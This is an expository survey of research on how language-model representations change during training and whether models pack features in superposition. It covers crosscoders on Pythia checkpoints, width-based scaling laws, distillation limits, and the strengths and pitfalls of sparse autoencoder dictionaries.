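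Training after pretraining can raise or lower the effective rank. In an 8-billion-parameter model, Li and colleagues found that the effective rank rose during fine-tuning on example answers and on human preferences, but fell during reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. After reinforcement learning, the model solved more competition maths problems than before when it had 16 attempts at each, but fewer when it had 256. Li and colleagues suggest that the fall in rank made its answers less varied.

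### Following one feature across checkpoints

Effective rank doesn't show which features appear or disappear. A sparse autoencoder can estimate the features at one checkpoint, but it is hard to match features between autoencoders trained separately on different checkpoints. Even two autoencoders trained on the same hidden vectors from different random starts learn partly different features.

One alternative is to train a dictionary on the final checkpoint and apply it to earlier ones. *The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) did this with Pythia-12B and a dictionary of 512 features for school and university subjects. Fewer than 3% of the concepts were active during the first 1,000 steps, and more than 99% were active at the end. The share fell by 32 percentage points from step 20,000 to step 30,000, then rose by 56 points over the next 10,000 steps. These figures are hard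 to interpret because a feature that existed at an earlier checkpoint, but along a different direction than in the final one, would look absent.

A crosscoder avoids this problem by learning one dictionary for all checkpoints, with a separate direction for each feature at each checkpoint. If hₜ(x) is checkpoint t's hidden vector for input x, the crosscoder calculates

f(x) = σ(Σₜ Eₜhₜ(x) + b) and ĥₜ(x) = Dₜf(x) + cₜ.

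The first equation combines the hidden vectors from all checkpoints into one list of feature values, f(x), most of which are zero. The second uses those values to reconstruct each checkpoint's hidden vector, with the directions for checkpoint t in the columns of Dₜ. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty that grows with each feature's value times the length of its direction. If a checkpoint lacks a feature, a long direction for that feature would increase both the error and the penalty, so training shrinks it to almost zero. The length therefore indicates how strongly each checkpoint represents the feature.

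Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, checked this interpretation with linear probes. For each feature, they trained a probe at every checkpoint to detect when the feature was active. The probes made fewer errors at checkpoints where the feature's direction was longer, and the correlation between error and length averaged −0.87.

### When features form

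Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders on the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, using 32 checkpoints from step 0 to step 143,000. Their largest dictionary had 98,304 features.

Some features existed in the randomly initialised network before any training. They weakened suddenly around step 128, recovered and then gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training. At about the same time, nearly all feature directions turned almost perpendicular to their previous directions. They continued to rotate afterwards, but much more slowly.

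Most features that formed during training were present in over 60% of the checkpoints. Because 11 of the 32 checkpoints come from before step 1,000, a feature that forms at step 1,000 and lasts until the end appears in only 66% of them. Most of these features therefore lasted for nearly all of the training that followed their formation.

More complex features tended to peak later. Ge and colleagues had a language model rate the complexity of 100 features, and the ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with peak time, so complexity accounts for only about 10% of the variation in peak time. The order is clearer when features are grouped by type. Features that respond to the previous token arose between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features and features that respond to the wider context mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Induction features help the model continue a repeated phrase.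 For example, if a text contains "Harry Potter", an induction feature becomes active when "Harry" appears again and helps predict "Potter".

Some features formed abruptly and others gradually, so these results only partly resemble the separate steps of the linear theory.

The loss falls rapidly before step 1,000, even though few lasting features have formed by then. Ge and colleagues found that in this period the models were mostly learning how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow which. The loss approached the lowest value possible from these statistics alone.

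Ge and colleagues also added up the features' capacities to measure how much of the layer they occupied. The total fell at first, began to rise around the turning point and reached about 70% of the layer's width in Pythia-160M. They think the original features lost capacity to the new ones. This measurement concerns superposition, the first sense of compression. It need not follow the effective rank, because capacity depends on the lengths of the directions and the angles between them, while variance also depends on how often and how strongly each feature is active.

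### From word pieces to grammar

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, asked which features a model uses for a given task. They trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on groups of two or three checkpoints from Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and the multilingual BLOOM-1B. The main task was subject–verb agreement, for example choosing "are" over "is" after a plural subject.

They estimated how much setting each feature to zero would shift probability from the correct verb towards the wrong one. They then divided the size of this effect at each checkpoint by the total over all three checkpoints. The table shows these shares for four features of Pythia-1B after 1, 4 and 286 billion training tokens.

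| What the feature detects | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Detectors for particular word pieces generally faded, while detectors for grammatical categories became more important. The model's accuracy rose from about 50% to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens, then stayed almost constant. Even so, the model relied on partly different features at 286 billion tokens than at 4 billion. Representations can therefore keep changing long after benchmark accuracy stops improving.

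BLOOM-1B also developed more general features. After 6 billion tokens, it had a separate detector for main verbs in English, and most of the features shared between languages concerned punctuation. By 341 billion tokens, the ten most important features for each language overlapped much more, especially between English, French, Spanish and Portuguese. Hindi shared fewer features with the other languages, and most of the shared ones still detected punctuation or brackets.

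Bayazit and colleagues labelled the features by hand, which involves some subjective judgement. Features from very early checkpoints were the hardest to interpret. The researchers estimated the features' effects from gradients instead of removing each feature in turn.

### When the output lags behind

These effects depend on the model's output probabilities, which may not yet reflect information already in its hidden vectors. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave an early checkpoint of Pythia-1B the phrase "The keys to the cabinet". The model ranked "is" above "are", but when they replaced only its output matrix with the one from the end of training, the same hidden vector gave "are" the higher probability. Linear probes also recovered whether the subject was singular or plural before the model's answers showed it.

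To test the cause, He and colleagues trained small models that differed only in how fast the output matrix learned. When the matrix learned faster, the gap closed sooner, with little effect on the final loss.

They also applied a crosscoder to the output matrix and found that the matrix reorganised between about steps 512 and 1,600. Pythia-1B reaches 1 billion tokens around step 500 and 4 billion around step 2,000, so some of the change that Bayazit and colleagues saw between those checkpoints could come from the output matrix. Ge and colleagues dated features using hidden vectors, so their dates don't have this problem.

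Several measurements on Pythia models place large changes in the first 1% or so of training.

| Training step | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Around 128 | Features from the random network weaken | Ge and colleagues |
| 256 to 512 | Hidden vectors in deep layers start to resemble those of fully trained models | Song and colleagues |
| 512 to 1,600 | The output matrix reorganises | He and colleagues |
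| Around 1,000 | Most lasting features begin to form, and feature directions turn | Ge and colleagues |

### Do rank and information tell the same story?

Three groups have described different events as a phase of compression in language models. Ge and colleagues link the change at step 1,000 to the two phases of the information bottleneck theory. In Pythia, the learning rate also rises for about the first 1% of training, so the change at step 1,000 falls near the end of the initial collapse in effective rank. Li and colleagues describe a later contraction.

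Conklin and colleagues found expansion and compression in the amount of information that representations contain about the input, which is the third sense of compression. These changes don't always match the changes in effective rank.

| Model | Effective rank | Information about the input |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | Contracts | Expands, then oscillates without lasting compression |
| OLMo-2 7B | Contracts | Compresses |
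| Pythia-1.4B | Contracts | Compresses |
| Pythia-6.9B | Contracts | Still expanding late in training |

The disagreement appears in both a 1B model and a 6.9B model, so size alone doesn't explain it. It can arise because the information estimate subtracts H(Z|X) from H(Z), the overall spread of the hidden vectors, while effective rank is closer to H(Z) alone. For example, if H(Z) falls from 0.8 to 0.6 while H(Z|X) falls from 0.5 to 0.3, the hidden vectors become less spread out but the information estimate stays at 0.3.

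The two groups also used different vectors. Li and colleagues took the last layer at the final token of each passage, and their measure depends on the vectors' lengths. Conklin and colleagues ignored length and averaged over all layers and positions. Computing both measures from the same vectors would show how much of the disagreement comes from these choices.

The effective-rank evidence for OLMo-2 1B is also less clear than the table suggests. In their fine-tuning experiments, Li and colleagues report that this model's effective rank was higher after more pretraining, so its representations must have expanded during part of that period. Whether a 1B model compresses may therefore depend on which part of training researchers examine, as well as how they measure compression.

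## Do language models pack features as toy models predict?

Researchers have tested whether trained language models use superposition, the first sense of compression, as toy models do. Some check whether loss falls with model width as toy models predict, and others try to extract the features themselves.

### Two predictions about width

Liu and colleagues derived two predictions from the toy model in which they varied weight decay. In that model, the i-th most frequent feature is active with probability pᵢ proportional to 1/i^α, so frequencies fall more steeply when α is larger.

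Suppose that a layer of width m stores only the m most frequent features, one per dimension. The loss then comes entirely from the features it drops. Active values lie evenly between 0 and 2, so their average square is 4/3 and the loss is

L = (4/3)(pₘ₊₁ + pₘ₊₂ + … + pₙ).

If α is above 1 and there are many more features than dimensions, this sum shrinks like 1/m^(α − 1). The loss follows the tail of the frequency distribution.

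If the layer instead stores every feature along overlapping directions, the loss comes from interference, which depends on the squared overlaps between directions. When there are many more features than the layer's m dimensions, the squared overlaps can be as small as about 1/m, the Welch limit. The loss should therefore fall as 1/m, largely regardless of the feature frequencies. Guo and colleagues' formula gives the same law above the critical width.

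An exception occurs when feature frequencies fall very steeply. Liu and colleagues estimate that a layer can fit only about m²/2 directions with overlaps this small, so the rarest features must overlap more. They observed that the exponent in their trained networks was roughly the larger of 1 and 2(α − 1), but they did not derive this rule.

| α | Fall in loss when width doubles, only frequent features stored | Fall in loss when width doubles, all features stored |
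|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 13% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 29% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 75% |

The researchers tested the second prediction with 10,240 features and widths from 8 to 1,024. When the networks stored all the features, the fitted exponents were 1.01 for frequencies that fell exponentially with rank, 1.0 for a power law and 0.89 for a linear decline. When the networks stored only the frequent features, the loss followed a power law only if the frequencies did.

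### Tests on four model families

To apply the predictions to language models, Liu and colleagues treated each token as a feature. In four text collections, α was close to 1, as in Zipf's law, and at that value the two predictions differ widely. With a vocabulary of 50,000, doubling the width from 1,000 to 2,000 would lower the loss from imperfect storage by only 18% if the model stored just the most frequent tokens, but by half if it stored every token.

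"Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling" examines the output matrix, which has one row per token, in OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. Every row had a nonzero length, so no model had dropped a token completely. The mean squared overlap between rows was roughly 1/m, where m is the width of the model's hidden state, although the data were noisy and the paper did not fit a line to them.

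They then measured each model's loss on the four text collections and fitted

L = C/m^a + L₀.

The fit used the same C and a for all models and a separate constant L₀ for each combination of model family and text collection, giving 18 fitted parameters in total. The exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04.

For the Chinchilla models, which DeepMind trained to study how to balance model size and data, the exponent was inferred from published results. The loss fell with the number of parameters N as 1/N^0.35, and N grew with width m as m^2.52, so the loss fell with width as 1/m^(0.88 ± 0.06). Like the earlier result, this exponent is close to 1. If models dropped rare tokens, the loss would be expected to fall very slowly with width.

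### What these tests leave open

The nonzero rows are weak evidence about what training did. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can't fit into a few thousand dimensions without overlap, and the rows of an untrained output matrix also have nonzero lengths. Shi and colleagues adopt a definition that requires a decoder to be able to recover each feature, and row lengths don't show whether one can.

The overlap test has a similar problem, because random directions also have a mean squared overlap of 1/m, so an untrained matrix would pass it too. In a stricter comparison on the toy models, Liu and colleagues found that the overlaps of the best-represented features usually varied less than those of random vectors. They report no such comparison for the language models. Their explanation of the loss could still hold if training found no special arrangement, since random directions already give overlaps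 of the required size. But it does require that those overlaps are what limits the loss.

That link is the least certain part. Liu and colleagues extend it from the toy model's squared error to the −log p loss by assuming that the final hidden vector points exactly along the correct token's row of the output matrix. Under that assumption, they show that small overlaps raise the loss roughly in proportion to their squares. The assumption leaves out every error the model makes while working out which token should come next. The output matrix also doesn't show how earlier layers store concepts such as "is written in French", which don't correspond to single tokens.

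The loss fit can't isolate width either, because wider models in the four families also have more parameters and usually more layers. Parameter count N grew roughly as width m^2.5, so a loss that falls as 1/m^0.91 also falls as about 1/N^0.36. The Chinchilla exponent likewise comes from converting a known result about parameter count, so it agrees with the theory but doesn't test width separately.

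### Other explanations of the same curve

Several theories explain without superposition why larger models have lower losses. Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a network learns separate skills, called quanta, starting with the most frequent. If the number of quanta a model learns is proportional to its size N, and the frequency of the i-th most common quantum falls as 1/i^(1 + a), the loss falls as 1/N^a. The same mathematics applies when a model drops rare features.

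Token frequencies, with α close to 1, count against the idea that models drop rare tokens. They don't rule out the quanta account, because skills could have a different distribution. Quanta whose frequencies fell as 1/i^1.35 would give the Chinchilla exponent of 0.35.

In data-manifold theories, the inputs lie near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the data, and a larger model approximates the target function on that surface more finely. In one version, the error falls as 1/N^(c/D), where D is the surface's number of dimensions and c is a constant. If c is 4, for example, a surface with about 11 dimensions would also give an exponent of 0.35.

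Liu and colleagues also cite a theory that predicts a 1/m law without superposition. In that theory, many parameters perform the same task with independent noise, and a wider network averages over more of them. Liu and colleagues object that the theory applies mainly to networks with more capacity than the task needs, and they think language models don't have this excess capacity.

| Explanation | Source of the remaining loss | What sets the exponent |
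|---|---|---|
| Overlapping features | Interference between stored features | Geometry, unless frequencies fall very steeply |
| Quanta | Rare skills not yet learned | How fast skill frequencies fall |
| Data manifold | Coarse approximation of the target | Number of dimensions of the data |
| Averaging | Noise in repeated computations | Statistics of averaging |

Changing the training data would help distinguish these explanations. The exponent should change under the second and third, but stay near 1 under the other two unless the new frequencies fall off very steeply. Liu and colleagues evaluated the same trained models on four text collections, which is a weaker test because the training data stayed the same.

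### Separating width from depth

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, extended the theory to include depth and training time. With ℓ layers and a training time τ, defined as the sum of the learning rates over all steps, they propose that

L = c₁/τ^(1/3) + c₂/m + c₃/ℓ + L₀.

The first term represents unfinished training, the second interference between features, and the third imperfect processing by the layers. They attribute the third to layers making similar small corrections with errors that partly average out. They think data and architecture change the coefficients but not the exponents.

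The formula also explains how loss scales with parameters. A transformer has about 12m²ℓ parameters, so doubling both width and depth multiplies N by eight while halving the second and third terms. Those terms therefore fall as 1/N^(1/3), and the exponent is close to the 0.35 measured for Chinchilla. When a fixed training budget is split optimally, the formula attributes half of the avoidable loss to training time, a third to width and a sixth to depth. Superposition would then explain an important part of that loss, but not most of it.

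The evidence for the three terms is uneven. Liu and Gore let the time exponent vary for four Pythia models and got values between 0.31 and 0.37. For width and depth, they fixed both exponents at 1 and fitted three coefficients to the final losses of only six Pythia models, which they acknowledge is less conclusive. The Chinchilla models cover more shapes and also fit the formula. In a third family, Farseer, width is exactly proportional to depth, so its losses cannot be used to separate the width and depth terms.

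The theories may also apply to different stages of training. One uses language statistics to predict that the loss falls as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.14 to 0.19. Liu and Gore find that this matches early training, but that the exponent is closer to 1/3 later. They suggest that the structure of the data sets the exponent while the model's predictions are still spread over many tokens, and that the softmax sets it once the predictions become more confident.

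An experiment on model shape fits the formula less well. If both exponents are 1, the best ratio of width to depth is constant, so the best depth grows as N^(1/3). In *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained small language models in 152 shapes and found that the best depth grew as N^0.46. At that rate, a model with ten times as many parameters needs 2.9 times as many layers, compared with 2.2 times under the formula. But their models had at most 50 million parameters, and Liu and Gore expect the formula to hold only for large, well-trained models. The loss also changes little near the best shape, which makes that shape hard to locate precisely.

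### Narrow students of a wider model

Researchers can also vary width through distillation, which trains a small model (the student) to match the output probabilities of a larger one (the teacher). Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, argue that a student's loss stops falling when its layers are too narrow for the teacher's features.

In their theory, a student keeps the most important features and loses the rest. If each feature is active with probability p, a layer of width m keeps at most m/(p ln(1/p)) features. The critical width for keeping all n features is therefore np ln(1/p). This matches Guo and colleagues' formula, Ē ln(n/Ē), because the average number of active features, Ē, is np.

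To estimate these quantities, they trained a sparse autoencoder on a middle layer of Pythia-410M, the teacher. It found 28,665 features in use, with about 218 active at once. That gives a critical width of 1,065, slightly more than the teacher's width of 1,024. The estimate depends on the autoencoder, because its sparsity penalty influences how many features are active and its size limits how many it can find.

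They then trained five students that differed from the teacher only in width. They calculated a prediction for each student by adding up the average squared activations of the dropped features and multiplying the total by a constant fitted to the students' losses. The table compares this prediction with how much each student's loss exceeded the widest student's.

| Student width | Features kept, by the formula | Measured loss | Excess over the widest student | Predicted excess |
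|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 3,446 | 1.320 | 0.734 | 0.713 |
| 256 | 6,892 | 1.008 | 0.422 | 0.359 |
| 512 | 13,784 | 0.733 | 0.147 | 0.100 |
| 768 | 20,676 | 0.652 | 0.066 | 0.014 |
| 1,024 | 27,568 | 0.586 | 0 | 0.001 |

The formula correctly predicts that narrower students do worse, and Sarkar and Deka report that a straight-line fit between predicted and measured losses explains 99.3% of the variance. On that basis, they attribute 56% of the narrowest student's loss to dropped features. But at width 768, the measured excess is almost five times the predicted one. Dividing features strictly into kept and lost seems to miss a more gradual effect of width.

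The widest student's loss of 0.586 is also hard to explain by geometry. This student has the same width and depth as the teacher, so some setting of its weights should reproduce the teacher exactly. The loss, which Sarkar and Deka treat as a baseline set by the architecture, must therefore come mostly from training, which used about 490 million tokens, less than 0.2% of the number the teacher saw. The narrower students may also be undertrained, although another 10,000 steps lowered the narrowest student's loss by only 2.8%.

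These students isolate the effect of width better than the model families do, because their depth stayed fixed. Sarkar and Deka found that the loss fell towards a constant roughly as 1/m^0.47, much more slowly than 1/m. This is only weak evidence that the 1/m law doesn't hold everywhere, because training was short and the objective was different.

Sarkar and Deka also did not observe any particular feature disappear. Linear probes for six broad properties, including whether a text was in French or contained code, worked about as well on the narrowest student as on the teacher. They suggest that the student lost thousands of finer features instead. Testing this would require checking each student for the teacher's individual features, which they leave for future work.

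### Millions of dictionary entries

The most direct evidence that language models store many features comes from sparse autoencoders trained on the models' hidden vectors. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) trained three sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. It counted a dictionary entry as dead if the entry was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

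| Dictionary entries | Dead | In use |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |

On average, fewer than 300 dictionary entries were active for each token, so the features were sparse, as the toy models require. Many had a clear meaning. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images, even though the dictionary was trained only on text. Changing the strength of such features altered the model's output in the expected way, so at least these directions affect its behaviour.

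The largest dictionary still left out concepts that the model had learned. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London, for example, but Templeton and colleagues found entries for only about 60% of them. A missing entry therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the feature. Rare concepts generally needed larger dictionaries, as expected if autoencoders learn more frequent features first. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the hidden vectors and may have missed low-variance features.

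The same numbers could also overstate how many features there are. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, studied how an autoencoder divides its entries among features. A feature that is either present or absent needs only one entry, but a feature that varies around a circle can use dozens, each covering a short arc, because every additional entry slightly lowers the autoencoder's loss.

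If adding entries for a common multi-dimensional feature keeps lowering the loss more than learning another rare feature would, an autoencoder will use most of its entries on the common one. In a simulation with a single such feature, an autoencoder with 100 million entries found only 3 million features. But when the toy features also varied in strength, the benefit of extra entries soon ran out. Michaud and colleagues couldn't determine which case applies to real models.

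So dictionary size is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the number of features. The number of entries in use also kept growing with dictionary size across the three autoencoders, with no sign of leveling off at a natural total.

### Good scores from barely trained dictionaries

Researchers usually judge a dictionary by how well it reconstructs hidden vectors and how well its entries detect known properties. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether a dictionary can score well on these measures without learning the network's features. It compared fully trained autoencoders with versions in which either the encoder or the decoder was frozen at random starting values. The encoder calculates the feature values, and the decoder holds the dictionary directions.

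The frozen versions did only modestly worse than fully trained autoencoders when their reconstructions replaced a language model's hidden vectors. When probes could use five dictionary entries to detect a property, the gap was 3% to 8%. Another version, whose decoder directions could move only slightly from their random starting points, closely matched the fully trained autoencoders on the replacement test and sometimes did better.

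These results show that good scores on these tests are weak evidence that a dictionary's directions are the ones the network uses. Language models may still have the features that researchers have found.

### Recovered features with no effect

Bal tested whether changing a recovered feature affects the output, using a toy network whose true features were known. The network had 8 hidden dimensions and received 32 features of decreasing importance, each active 5% of the time. It stored 22 and dropped the 10 least important. Bal then trained sparse autoencoders with 128 dictionary entries on the network's hidden vectors, and counted a feature as recovered if the absolute cosine similarity between its true direction and any entry's direction was at least 0.90.

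The better autoencoder, which allowed four active entries at a time, recovered all 22 stored features. For each feature, Bal presented inputs with only that feature active and set the matching entry to zero. In 2 of the 22 cases, this changed nothing because the entry had never been active. Its direction still matched the feature's almost perfectly. A poorer autoencoder that allowed 13 active entries recovered 18 features, and zeroing the matching entry had no effect for 3 of them.

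The paper's abstract gives a much higher figure of 77%. This comes from an earlier run of the poorer autoencoder and counts 17 of 22 best matches, although only one of the 17 reached the 0.90 threshold.

Pairs of opposed features explain both failures in the better autoencoder. The toy network had stored two features in opposite directions, and the autoencoder had learned one entry for the line they shared. The autoencoder can't make an entry negative, so this one was active for the first feature and never for the second. Monitoring the entry would therefore always miss the second feature. But manually setting the entry to a negative value produced the second feature in the output, with little effect on the others.

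A dictionary can therefore represent two opposed features with one entry, which hides the kind of sharing that toy models predict. It isn't clear how often this happens in language models. Bal tested 83 concepts on a published autoencoder for GPT-2 small and found close matches for only seven. One of those matches was never active when its concept was present, but seven matches are too few to estimate a rate.

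### Counting effective features

Bereska and colleagues' entropy-based count gives little weight to dictionary entries that are rarely or weakly active. In one early feedforward layer of Pythia-70M, about 21,000 entries were active, but the effective count was only 5,600 features, or about 11 for each of the layer's 512 dimensions. A figure caption in the same paper gives 10,000 for this layer, or about 20 per dimension, so the published value is uncertain by a factor of nearly two.

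The count depends on how the autoencoder was trained. When the dictionary was enlarged on a small artificial task, the count levelled off if the sparsity penalty was strong enough but kept rising if it was weak. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend comparing networks measured with the same settings instead of treating the count as the literal number of features.

Such comparisons can test a central prediction of the toy models, that superposition requires sparse features. Bereska and colleagues studied small transformers that reverse or sort short sequences, tasks in which most features are probably needed on every input. They counted about 12 effective features for reversing and 10 for sorting. When they gave the hidden vectors fewer dimensions than that, the count fell with the width and the networks began to fail at the task, instead of packing several features into each dimension.
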